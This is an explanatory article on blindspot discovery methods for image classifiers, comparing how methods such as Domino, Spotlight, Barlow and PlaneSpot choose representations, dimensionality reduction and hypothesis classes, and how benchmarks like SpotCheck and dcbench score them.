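# Blindspot discovery methods for image classifiers: choosing the image representation, the dimensionality reduction and the hypothesis class

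## What the methods look for, and the three choices each one makes

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "collapsed lung" or "animal". Developers usually judge a classifier by a single figure, such as its accuracy on a few thousand labelled test images. A classifier can score well overall and still fail on one recognisable kind of image. A group of such images is called a blindspot, and blindspot discovery methods search for these groups without being given a description of them in advance.

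*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case, in which a neural network detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing yields 0.5. It was 0.87 over all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 on those with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Four in five of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the easier cases dominated the overall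 figure. The easier cases were also less urgent, since a patient with a drain is already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) trained a network to tell women's faces from men's. It was wrong on 5.4% of the test photographs overall, but on 23.1% of the women and 0.7% of the men. The overall rate is closer to the men's because women made up only 21% of the photographs (0.21 × 23.1 + 0.79 × 0.7 ≈ 5.4). Each group counts in proportion to its size, so a group that makes up 2% of the images can lower overall accuracy by at most two percentage points, even if the network gets every one of them wrong. Kim and colleagues could compute the error rate for each group only because their test photographs had gender labels, whereas nobody had labelled the chest drains until a radiologist suspected that they mattered.

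### Poor performance and a shared concept

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the definition that the following sections use. Let f be the classifier and D the set of labelled images. A blindspot is a coherent subset Ψ of D for which

p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D \ Ψ).

Here p is a performance measure, such as recall (the share of a class's images that the classifier recognises), and D \ Ψ is the set of images in D outside Ψ. Images are "coherent" if they share a concept that a person can state, such as "zebras with people" or "pneumothorax without a drain".

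The sign ≪ doesn't specify how large the gap has to be. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires average performance inside the group to fall short of average performance outside it by more than a margin ε, which depends on the application. Its experiments set ε to ten percentage points of accuracy. Other researchers compare the group with the whole dataset instead of the rest of it, as in the formula that *GH-ESD* (2025) attributes to traditional methods. For a measure that is a simple average, such as accuracy, the gap with the whole dataset equals the gap with the rest multiplied by one minus the group's share of the data. A group that makes up a tenth of the images and trails the rest by ten points trails the whole by nine, so the choice matters little for small groups.

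Papers use different terms for much the same idea. Many call a set of examples with a common characteristic a "slice" and a blindspot an "error slice" or "underperforming slice", so a "slice discovery method" is a blindspot discovery method. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* lists "subgroup", "subpopulation" and "stratum" as near-synonyms of "slice".

Both halves of the definition are necessary, because poor performance alone is trivial to find. A random sample of the classifier's mistakes has an error rate of 100% but, as Plumb and colleagues point out, may fit no single description. Sorting the images by loss does not help much either. Loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it is largest where a network is confident and wrong. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) looked at the highest-loss images of a classifier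 for perceived gender and found a mix of covered faces, bad lighting, blur and faces partly out of the frame. Among photographs of everyday objects, the highest-loss images often had strange labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel in a tree holding a slice. Among product reviews, nearly all the highest-loss examples had the wrong star rating. On the same faces, their own method returned groups that a person could name, such as faces in profile and young children.

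*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, illustrates how this helps an auditor. The researchers tested how well a widely used network tells cars from other objects in 50,000 photographs. Its AUC was 0.9977, and it made 155 mistakes at the usual threshold. Trends are hard to find by scrolling through those 155 images, some of which show cars that the dataset labels as something else. Domino, their discovery method, returned groups such as car interiors, racecars and police vehicles. It also returned a group whose images had nothing visible in common, so a method's output still needs checking. Once a group has a name, the developer can decide whether it matters. Stanford AI Lab remarks that a maker of self-driving cars may not care whether a network recognises car interiors, whereas a broadcaster of motor racing would care a great deal about racecars.

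A group of images that share a concept is a blindspot only if the classifier also performs poorly on it. If the classifier recognises zebras as reliably as it recognises other animals, the zebra images share a concept but are not a blindspot.

The two requirements can also conflict. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors might return only the misclassified 10%, and an auditor who saw only those images could easily conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. To avoid this, a method has to use the errors to locate the group but also include the correctly classified images that share the concept.

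### Inputs, outputs and missing information

A blindspot discovery method takes the classifier f and the labelled images D and returns a list of image groups, Ψ̂₁ to Ψ̂ₖ, with the most important first. The hat marks them as suspected blindspots. A person then looks through each group and tries to describe its concept in words. The developer can then collect more images of that kind or retrain the classifier with a procedure that protects weak groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe the output slightly differently, as a set of functions that return yes or no for any labelled image, so the developer can also apply them to images outside D.

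Plumb and colleagues define the problem so that a method must work without metadata, such as records of the patient's age, the camera or the presence of a drain. Such records are common in research benchmarks but much rarer elsewhere, and somebody has to anticipate a failure before recording the attribute behind it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures in medical imaging do not always correspond to the metadata developers have. The method also works without counterfactual images, which are altered copies such as the same X-ray with the drain erased. It does not require the developer to have built or trained the classifier in any particular way. Nobody guides the search the way the radiologist did in the pneumothorax study, and people only inspect the resulting groups.

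Coherence is a human judgement, but under these restrictions a method can't use human input. As a substitute, all the methods below turn each image into a list of numbers and assume that images with similar numbers are likely to share a concept.

### Features, distances and clusters

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The final layer computes a score for each class, and the layers before it are called hidden layers. In ResNet-18, a small standard network, the last hidden layer produces 512 numbers, which are the classifier's own features. A list of numbers that stands for an image is called an image representation, or embedding.

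If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each image is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The distance between two images a and b is the straight-line distance, √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a₅₁₂ − b₅₁₂)²]. d'Eon and colleagues base their method on the observation that similar inputs tend to lie close together in the last hidden layer.

The representation can also come from a different model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains one network to compress an image into a short code (strictly, a probability distribution over codes) and another to rebuild the image from that code. Training therefore pushes the code to keep as much of the image as it can, including details the audited classifier doesn't need. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, also pairs two networks, one for images and one for text. Training moves each image close to its own caption in a shared space, so images with similar meanings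 tend to be close together.

Clustering sorts points into groups whose members lie near one another. The simplest common procedure, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried it on the hidden-layer features of the pneumothorax images. It roughly separated images with drains from those without, even though it had no labels for drains. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster where the network made many errors, against 84% in the cluster where it made few.

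A Gaussian mixture is a softer form of clustering. It describes the data as several bell-shaped clouds, where cloud j has a centre μⱼ, a spread Cⱼ and a share αⱼ of the points. The probability that an image with representation z belongs to cloud j is

P(j | z) = αⱼ N(z; μⱼ, Cⱼ) / [α₁ N(z; μ₁, C₁) + … + αₖ N(z; μₖ, Cₖ)],

where N(z; μ, C) is the height at z of the bell curve with centre μ and spread C. An image deep inside one cloud belongs to it almost entirely, while an image between two clouds may belong half to each.

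### One image from start to finish

Plumb and colleagues' method, PlaneSpot, combines these pieces in a simple way. Suppose a classifier detects whether a photograph contains an animal, and one test photograph shows a zebra beside a person. The correct label is "animal", but the classifier assigns that label a confidence of only 0.2.

PlaneSpot first takes the classifier's last-hidden-layer features for the zebra photograph and every other image labelled "animal". It then reduces each image's features to two numbers with scvis, a technique from cell biology designed to keep neighbouring points together, and rescales both numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The zebra photograph might now be the point (0.7, 0.3) on a plane. PlaneSpot adds a third number, the confidence of 0.2 multiplied by a weight w. The confidence is the error signal, the information about mistakes that a method uses alongside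 the representation, and w sets how much it counts relative to the position on the plane.

A Gaussian mixture then groups the resulting points into clusters. PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that favors a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. Ideally, the photograph ends up in a cluster with other photographs of zebras and people, including some that the classifier got right.

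The last step ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by the number of errors in them. A cluster with 40 mistakes among 50 images scores 0.8 × 40 = 32. One with 5 mistakes among 5 images scores 5, and one with 100 mistakes among 1,000 scores 10. This ranking favours clusters that have a high error rate and are fairly large. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, multiply a group's error rate by its share of all errors, which gives the same ordering because it only divides every score by the total number of errors.

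### Six methods compared

The zebra example involves the three choices that Plumb and colleagues use to organise the field. A designer has to choose the image representation, whether and how to reduce its dimensions, and the hypothesis class, which is the set of rules from which the method picks one to decide whether an image belongs to a blindspot. For example, a linear model scores each image by a weighted sum of its features. Gaussian clusters group images into compact clouds. A decision tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests, each checking whether one feature is above some value.

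Some of the six methods below were first developed for purposes other than auditing. Kim and colleagues search for groups on which the classifier performs poorly so that they can then correct its predictions for those groups. GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), clusters the images of each class in order to train a second classifier to do well on its worst cluster. Singla and colleagues designed Barlow for engineers who want short explanations of failures.

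| Method | Year | Image representation | Dimensionality reduction | Hypothesis class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | 2019 | VAE code | None | Linear model |
| GEORGE | 2020 | Classifier's own features | UMAP to 2 dimensions, or a single "loss component" | Gaussian clusters |
| Spotlight | 2021 | Classifier's own features | None | Compact region around a centre |
| Barlow | 2021 | Features of a separate, adversarially robust network | Selection of 20 features | Shallow decision tree |
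| Domino | 2022 | CLIP | PCA to 128 dimensions | Gaussian clusters |
| PlaneSpot | 2023 | Classifier's own features | scvis to 2 dimensions | Gaussian clusters |

Multiaccuracy, Barlow and PlaneSpot appeared as preprints a year before the dates shown. PCA (principal component analysis) keeps the directions along which the data vary most, while UMAP and scvis are designed to keep neighbouring points close together. The "loss component" is an image's position along the direction that separates the classes, which is roughly how wrong the classifier is about the image. An adversarially robust network is trained partly on images with small changes designed to mislead it, and people find its features easier to interpret.

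The entries mostly follow the table by Plumb and colleagues. That table leaves Barlow's dimensionality reduction blank, but in Barlow, Singla and colleagues keep only the 20 features that carry the most information about the errors. The table also classes Spotlight's rule as Gaussian, but the formula that d'Eon and colleagues give is a rounded bump that drops to exactly zero at a fixed distance from its centre, and a Gaussian never reaches zero.

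Later methods have mostly changed the representation and the membership rule. *HiBug2* (2025) first generates descriptive attributes for the images, then forms the groups from those attributes. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses named concepts that the classifier itself predicts as a step towards predicting the label. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) clusters X-rays by their mix of coarse and fine detail instead of by learned features.

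## Test a method on blindspots known in advance

Suppose a method searches an ordinary photo collection and returns ten groups of images, seven of which match weaknesses researchers had already documented. The other three may be false alarms, or they may be real blindspots that nobody had noticed. We also can't count the blindspots the method missed without a complete list of them.

Nobody can list every blindspot a classifier has on real photographs, because that would require naming every concept that some of the images share and measuring the classifier on each one. Even 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as "indoors" or "contains a person", define 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible groups, since each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored. Plumb and colleagues therefore consider a full enumeration unrealistic. Without a full list, researchers cannot measure a method's recall (the share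 of blindspots it finds) or its false discovery rate (the share of its groups that are false alarms). *HiBug2* reports that the field has no standard evaluation procedure.

D'Eon et al. and Singla et al., among others, reported the error rate or size of the groups their methods returned, but these are weak evidence of whether a group is coherent. Researchers can instead train a classifier to fail on a group they have chosen, called an induced blindspot, and then check whether a method finds it.

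### SpotCheck: simple pictures with flipped labels

SpotCheck, the test that Plumb and colleagues built, generates pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text. The objects can be normal-sized or small, blue or orange, and plain or striped. The background can be white or grey, and plain or speckled. For each dataset, SpotCheck varies six to eight of these features at random and fixes the rest. A ResNet-18 then learns to detect whether a picture contains a square.

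A blindspot in SpotCheck is a combination of five to seven feature values. For example, "a speckled background, an orange striped square, and text" specifies five features, because the square's presence, colour and texture count separately. Requiring the text to be orange adds a sixth. Most features take each of their two values equally often, so each added feature roughly halves the number of pictures in the blindspot.

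Each classifier gets one to three blindspots. SpotCheck flips the label of every training and validation picture inside them, so a picture with a square is labelled "no square". The test labels stay correct. The classifiers are right on about 99% of pictures outside the blindspots and on almost none inside, which makes another weak group unlikely. The researchers therefore have a complete list of each classifier's blindspots.

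Flipping every label is a crude intervention, and Plumb and colleagues tried gentler ones on 50 other combinations of dataset and blindspots. Flipping every label always made the classifier learn the intended blindspots. Flipping each label inside the blindspots with a probability of 50% did so in 36 of the 50 cases, and lowering the probability to 30% reduced that to 5. Leaving the blindspot pictures out of training did so in none.

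In the last alternative, missing training data probably failed to cause blindspots because a network that has never seen an orange striped square beside text has still seen orange squares, striped squares and text in other pictures, and can combine what it learned from them. Larger gaps in the data can do more damage. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) describes a training set of 30,000 images with two planted faults. Shape always went together with horizontal position, and only a limited range of orientations appeared. The classifier was right on 49.9% of held-out images, and the paper's audit identified both faults. Adding training images aimed at those faults raised accuracy to 79.0%.

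### The same test on photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated their experiment on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object. The classifier has to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. Some blindspots cover a single kind of object, such as zebras, while more specific ones also depend on whether a second object is present, as in "elephants with people" or "bicycles without a backpack". The researchers again flipped the training labels for the images in each blindspot.

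Researchers have less control with real photographs, because a network may fail to learn the intended mistake. Plumb and colleagues therefore kept a classifier only if its recall was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each blindspot than outside, which left 65 of 90 classifiers. More specific blindspots were harder to induce when a classifier was supposed to have several, so these 65 are not a random sample. The more specific blindspots made up 54% of the successfully induced blindspots in classifiers with one blindspot, but 40% in classifiers with three. Comparing these classifiers directly would therefore mix the effect of having more blindspots with the effect of having broader ones. To separate the two effects, Plumb and colleagues trained further sets of classifiers in which they varied one factor and held the other constant.

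A smaller experiment used OpenImages, another large photo collection. The task was to tell birds from other animals, with 8,000 images of each. Every blindspot was a kind of bird, such as chickens or eagles. The classifier learned all the intended blindspots in 48 of 49 cases.

In both collections, the classifier can also have blindspots that nobody induced. The researchers can count the induced blindspots a method finds, but a returned group that matches none of them may still be a true blindspot. They therefore report no false discovery rate for photographs.

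### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues had earlier built a larger test for Domino. It has 1,235 settings, each consisting of a dataset, a classifier trained on it and one or more known blindspots. Of these, 984 use natural images, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use EEG recordings of brain activity. The blindspots come from existing annotations, such as the 40 attributes of each celebrity portrait in CelebA or the hierarchy of classes in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Each blindspot therefore matches a concept that a person can state.

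The researchers surveyed published failures and imitated three causes:

- **Rare slices.** A subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data, as with patients who have an uncommon form of a disease.
- **Correlation slices.** The label correlates with some other attribute, with a strength between 0.2 and 0.8, so the classifier can use that attribute as a shortcut. It then fails where the two disagree, as on a collapsed lung without a chest drain.
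- **Noisy-label slices.** A subclass has wrong labels at a rate of 1% to 30%.

Two of these causes do not involve wrong labels, so the collection is more varied than SpotCheck. A setting counts only if the accuracy gap reaches Domino's ten-point margin.

Trained classifiers may have other blindspots, so a method that misses the listed one may have found another real one. For this reason, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers by drawing predictions at random. For natural images, the simulated classifier correctly classifies 40% of both positive and negative examples inside the blindspot, and 75% outside it. Its errors outside the blindspot are random, so they should not form a second coherent group. However, a simulated classifier has no hidden layers, so it cannot be used to test methods that search the classifier's own features.

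The public version of this test, dcbench, contains 886 settings. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found that many settings list more than one blindspot, and that the classifier does better on a number of these listed groups than it does overall. Those groups are not blindspots, but a method that correctly ignored them would lose points. Yu and colleagues therefore scored methods only on the worst-performing group in each setting.

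Correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 settings, but a high score on one is weak evidence that a method can find a concept. If a classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will be those without drains, so the false negatives alone come close to the blindspot. On the correlation slices with natural images, Domino did worse than a baseline that doesn't use the images at all. The baseline groups examples by their label and the classifier's prediction, which puts all false negatives in one group and all false positives in another.

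### How to score the returned groups

Plumb and colleagues start by asking how pure a returned group is. The blindspot precision of a returned group Ψ̂ₖ, measured against a true blindspot Ψₘ, is

BP(Ψ̂ₖ, Ψₘ) = |Ψ̂ₖ ∩ Ψₘ| / |Ψ̂ₖ|,

where the vertical bars count images. The group "belongs to" the blindspot if this share reaches a threshold λₚ, which SpotCheck sets at 0.8. The threshold is high because a person has to recognise the concept from the images. Plumb and colleagues point out that in results Sohoni and colleagues published for two photo datasets, as few as one in seven images in a returned group came from the true blindspot. That was better than chance but would still leave an auditor guessing.

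Precision alone would reward groups that are too narrow. In some of Domino's published examples, the true blindspot was "people wearing glasses" but the method returned men wearing glasses. An auditor who saw only those images might wrongly conclude that the classifier had a gender bias. The test therefore also measures blindspot recall:

BR(Ψ̂, Ψₘ) = |U ∩ Ψₘ| / |Ψₘ|,

where U is the union of all returned groups that belong to Ψₘ. The method "covers" the blindspot if this reaches a second threshold, λᵣ, which is also 0.8 in SpotCheck. Taking the union allows for a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" and concludes that the problem is zebras.

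The discovery rate is the share of true blindspots that the method covers. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no true blindspot.

Suppose that a classifier has one blindspot of 100 images and that a method returns three groups with no images in common:

| Returned group | Images in the group | Of these, in the true blindspot | Blindspot precision |
|---|---|---|---|
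| A | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| B | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
| C | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |

Groups A and B belong to the blindspot and together contain 45 + 36 = 81 of its images, so the recall is 0.81 and the method covers the blindspot. The discovery rate is 1. Group C belongs to no blindspot, so the false discovery rate is 1/3. If λₚ were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the method would return the same images, but group C would also belong to the blindspot, which would raise the recall to 0.96 and lower the false discovery rate to zero.

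SpotCheck's false discovery rate is more lenient than this example suggests. Plumb and colleagues start at the top of the method's list and count only the groups they need to compute the discovery rate, so they would ignore C if it came last. They also leave out every classifier for which the method covered no blindspot.

Another difficulty is that two different lists of blindspots can describe the same failures. For example, a classifier might fail on every picture with a circle or a grey background. One could list its blindspots as "circle" and "grey background without a circle", or just as well as "grey background" and "circle on a white background". The second list gets a discovery rate of zero when measured against the first, because its "grey background" group is split evenly between the two listed blindspots and its other group covers only half of the circles. SpotCheck avoids such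 cases by requiring any two blindspots to have opposite values for at least two features.

Eyuboglu and colleagues use a simpler measure, precision-at-10. They rank the images in each returned group by how strongly the method assigns them to it, then calculate the fraction of the top ten that lie in the true blindspot. Each true blindspot gets the score of its best-matching group. If the top ten images in group A all lay in the blindspot, the method would score 1.0, even though A contains fewer than half of the blindspot's images.

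*GH-ESD* gives a reason for preferring precision-at-10. Returned groups often split or merge the true ones, so recall depends on the rule for matching them, and precision-at-10 mostly avoids this problem. However, it ignores every image after the tenth. Konforti and colleagues measured both the top ten and the whole matched group on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The blindspots are the birds that appear on the opposite background. With an ordinary network, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.53, but only 5% of the images in the matched groups belonged to the true blindspots.

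All of these measures need known blindspots, but Yu and colleagues propose one that does not, called manifold compactness. It links every image to its ten nearest neighbours in a representation such as CLIP's and counts how many of these links, per image, stay inside the returned group. On dcbench, it ranked four methods in almost the same order as precision-at-10 did. However, it relies on neighbours in the chosen representation sharing a concept, which is one of the assumptions an evaluation ought to test. Yu and colleagues' own method searches directly for compact groups, so its high score on this measure is unsurprising.

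### What the scores show

Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on 100 SpotCheck classifiers and on the two photo collections. Each method received only the test images of the positive class (in SpotCheck, the pictures with squares) and could return up to ten groups. The researchers had tuned the methods on 20 other SpotCheck classifiers with known blindspots, an advantage no real auditor has. The table gives average discovery rates.

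| Test | Thresholds for precision / recall | Barlow | Spotlight | Domino | PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpotCheck | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| COCO | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| OpenImages | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

PlaneSpot comes first in every row, but its lead over Domino on photographs is uncertain. On COCO it leads by 0.10, and each average has a standard error of 0.05. On OpenImages it leads by only 0.04 with the same standard errors, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

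All four methods do far worse on COCO than on SpotCheck, even though the COCO thresholds are more lenient. The best one misses about half of the induced blindspots. The figures for OpenImages are higher, but covering a blindspot there required only 30% of its images and every blindspot was a single kind of bird, so they don't show that the methods work better on OpenImages. Plumb and colleagues warn against reading SpotCheck's discovery rates as estimates for realistic data.

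False discovery rates on SpotCheck were low: 0.02 for PlaneSpot, 0.03 for Barlow, 0.07 for Domino and 0.09 for Spotlight. Barlow's figure looks better than it should because the calculation excludes classifiers for which a method found nothing, and Barlow had the lowest discovery rate of the four.

As the number of blindspots rises from one to three, every method's average discovery rate falls and its false discovery rate rises. Earlier evaluations mostly used classifiers with a single blindspot, so they probably made the methods look better than they are. Specific blindspots are also harder to find. On SpotCheck, Barlow, Domino and PlaneSpot covered fewer blindspots as the number of defining features rose from five to seven, though Spotlight did not. On COCO, all four methods were worse at finding blindspots that depend on two objects. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when the classifier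 had one broad blindspot and worse when it had several, and an auditor does not know in advance which of these situations applies.

To see why the methods fail, Plumb and colleagues traced the images from the SpotCheck blindspots that each method had not covered. PlaneSpot had put 57% of these images in groups that merged two or more true blindspots, and the other three methods had put between 33% and 39% in such groups. The researchers then examined ten classifiers for which PlaneSpot's merging was especially common. In eight of them, a person could easily see the blindspots as separate patches on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, but the clustering step had failed to separate them.

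Domino identified 36% of the known blindspots on its own test, while no earlier method identified more than 23%. PlaneSpot did not exist yet, and it came last when Yu and colleagues later included it in their dcbench comparison. The figures are precision-at-10 in per cent, and MCSD is Yu and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
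| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

Several differences could explain why PlaneSpot drops from first place to last. The blindspots in the two evaluations have different causes, and precision-at-10 does not measure how much of a blindspot a method covers. Yu and colleagues also ran the methods they compared on CLIP features, whereas the original PlaneSpot uses the classifier's own features, so the table tests a different method from the one that did well on SpotCheck.

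### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still rely heavily on Waterbirds and CelebA, but their scores aren't comparable across papers. *GH-ESD* reports a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53. The gap may come from how each team chose the images to search. Konforti and colleagues drew their images from the training data, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare, rather than from the official validation set, where birds don't tend to match their backgrounds.

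If the score of 1.00 is right, Waterbirds is also too easy to separate good methods from better ones, because four methods in the *GH-ESD* comparison, including Domino, reach that score. On NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied contexts, Domino scores between 0.24 and 0.27 in the same comparison and GH-ESD between 0.64 and 0.69, depending on how strongly the researchers linked objects to contexts.

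*GH-ESD* also introduces GESD, a benchmark that starts from natural errors. To build it, a team at Apple ran four object detectors and a segmentation model (which outlines objects pixel by pixel) on about 12,000 images. Three experienced researchers studied the mistakes and defined 42 kinds of failure, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching mistakes to these descriptions. Finally, the team replaced every prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer.

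This last step gives a complete list of blindspots without forcing a model to learn wrong labels. It also makes the search easier than in practice, because every remaining mistake belongs to some blindspot, while a real model makes many scattered errors that a method has to ignore. On the detection part of GESD, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73 and HiBug2 had 0.63. The gap was wider when a language model judged whether each returned group was relevant to a true one. It judged 74% of GH-ESD's 102 groups relevant, against 36% of HiBug2's 3,666, and an auditor could realistically read only the shorter list.

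Konforti and colleagues compared their method, CB-SLICE, with five others on four datasets, including MNIST-Sum, in which a network adds two handwritten digits. CB-SLICE works only with networks that predict named concepts before predicting the class. On Waterbirds, it scored 0.78 or 0.83, depending on how the network was trained, and Domino scored 0.72 or 0.62 on the same networks. On MNIST-Sum, CB-SLICE scored 0.95 or 1.00, and no other method exceeded 0.50 on the same networks.

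In most of these comparisons, the best method was designed by the researchers who ran the test. The results may still be right, since people publish methods that do well in their own tests, but a result from an unrelated team deserves more weight. PlaneSpot's last place on dcbench shows how much a ranking can change.

### How induced blindspots differ from natural ones

Plumb and colleagues leave open whether a blindspot created by wrong labels resembles one that arises in ordinary training. One reason to expect a difference is that SpotCheck's classifiers are almost always right outside the blindspot and almost never right inside it, while performance gaps in ordinary training can be much smaller, as in the pneumothorax study.

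Flipped labels may also favour methods that search the classifier's own features. To misclassify only the chosen images, the network has to distinguish them from the rest, so its last hidden layer probably keeps them separate. A natural blindspot can instead arise because the network never learned to detect the feature that matters. In that case, searching the classifier's own features might reveal much less than the SpotCheck results suggest.

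With photographs, the check that a classifier has learned an intended blindspot can be misleading. For instance, a classifier might fail only on distant zebras, which could lower its recall on all zebras enough to pass the 20-point test. A method that correctly returned the distant zebras would then score lower for finding too few zebras. Induced blindspots are also limited to what annotators recorded. COCO's labels can define "elephants with people" but not a blindspot that depends on an object's texture. Plumb and colleagues suggest a check that needs no known blindspots, in which people describe each returned group and researchers then test the classifier on new images that fit the description.

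### Why a method's score cannot credit one design choice

Most of the methods differ in several choices at once, even when their hypothesis classes are grouped as broadly as Plumb and colleagues group them, so it is hard to tell from the discovery rates which choice helps. For example, PlaneSpot reduces its features to two dimensions and comes first on SpotCheck, but its other choices could also explain that result.

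| Comparison | Representation | Dimensionality reduction | Hypothesis class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot and Barlow | Different | Different | Different |
| PlaneSpot and Domino | Different | Different | Both Gaussian |
| PlaneSpot and Spotlight | Both the classifier's own features | Different | Both Gaussian |
| Domino and Spotlight | Different | Different | Both Gaussian |

PlaneSpot and Spotlight are the only two methods that differ in just one column, and even they form groups differently. PlaneSpot divides all the images into clusters, whereas Spotlight looks only for regions of high loss. The methods also use different error signals: PlaneSpot uses the classifier's confidence, Spotlight its loss, and Domino the label and the prediction. PlaneSpot's lead of 0.45 over Barlow on SpotCheck is therefore the combined effect of at least three changes. Even if the effects simply added up,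 we would know only that r + d + h = 0.45, where r, d and h are the contributions of the representation, the dimensionality reduction and the hypothesis class. Any one of them could be zero or negative.

The effects probably don't add up either. Spotlight beats Domino by 0.15 on SpotCheck and loses to it by 0.24 on COCO, although neither method changed between the two tests. Whatever helps Domino on COCO's photographs hurts it on SpotCheck's drawings of squares and circles. Finding out which component is responsible requires replacing one component while keeping the others fixed, as Plumb and colleagues and Eyuboglu and colleagues both did.

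## Choose the image representation: what each kind of feature records

Every method compares images through their representations, so it can find a blindspot only if the representation records what the images in that blindspot have in common. What a representation records depends on the task its network was trained on, because training favors information that helps with that task and does nothing to preserve the rest.

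Suppose a photograph shows a zebra beside a person at dusk. A network that detects animals has to record the stripes but can leave out the person. A network that matches photographs to captions has to record the zebra and the person, because a caption would probably mention both. A network that rebuilds photographs from a short code has to record the dim light, which affects every pixel, but may lose the person's face.

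### The classifier's own features

GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot search the classifier's own features. The auditor runs each image through the classifier and stores the activations of the last hidden layer, which requires no second model, no extra data and almost no extra computation. Spotlight needs only these activations and the loss on each image, so d'Eon and colleagues could also apply it to a product review classifier and a film recommender. However, the auditor needs access to the network's hidden activations. Customers of online image classification services often can't use this option because the services return only labels and scores.

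Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect blindspots to show up in these features. The final layer computes the classifier's output from the last hidden layer's features alone, so images with the same features get the same output. If the classifier is more accurate on one of two subgroups of the class "animal", such as zebras with people and zebras without, the features of the two subgroups must have different distributions, because identical distributions would give equal accuracy.

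The accuracy gap also sets a minimum for this difference. Let A be the set of feature vectors that the final layer labels correctly. If the classifier's accuracy is x on one subgroup and y on the other, then A contains a share x of the first and a share y of the second, so the two distributions differ by at least x − y. Sohoni and colleagues work through a case with two equally large subgroups, x = 0.9 and y = 0.6. With 100 images from each, the classifier gets 90 + 60 = 150 right and 10 + 40 = 50 wrong. The weaker subgroup supplies 80% of the mistakes, and the stronger one supplies 60% of the correct answers. A random split would give about 50% in each case, so dividing the images into right and wrong already partly separates the subgroups.

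The argument is sound, but its conclusion is too weak for an auditor. If the weaker subgroup makes up only 5% of the class, 1,000 images include 50 from that subgroup and 950 others. The classifier gets 20 of the 50 wrong and 95 of the 950. The accuracies are the same as before, but the weaker subgroup now accounts for only 17% of the mistakes.

The difference may also fail to match any concept. With two classes, the final layer bases its decision on a single score, a weighted sum of the features, so an accuracy gap only guarantees that the subgroups differ in that score. Blurred zebras, distant zebras and zebras behind a fence could all get the same low score for different reasons, and a person looking at the low-scoring images would see a mixture. Sohoni and colleagues used this score, which they call the "loss component", as the whole representation for two of their four datasets. They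 acknowledge that this is close to picking out the images the network got wrong.

One of the two was the portrait collection CelebA, where the network had to recognise blond hair. It did badly on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces. The best-matching cluster contained about 88% of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of its images. The classifier's mistakes separated blond men from the rest, as the argument predicts, but far from cleanly.

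A classifier can also discard the attribute that a person would use to describe a blindspot. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network that predicts gender may discard skin colour, because training only rewards accuracy on an unbalanced set of faces. The network's last layers might then hold little information about skin colour, even if the network fails on dark-skinned women.

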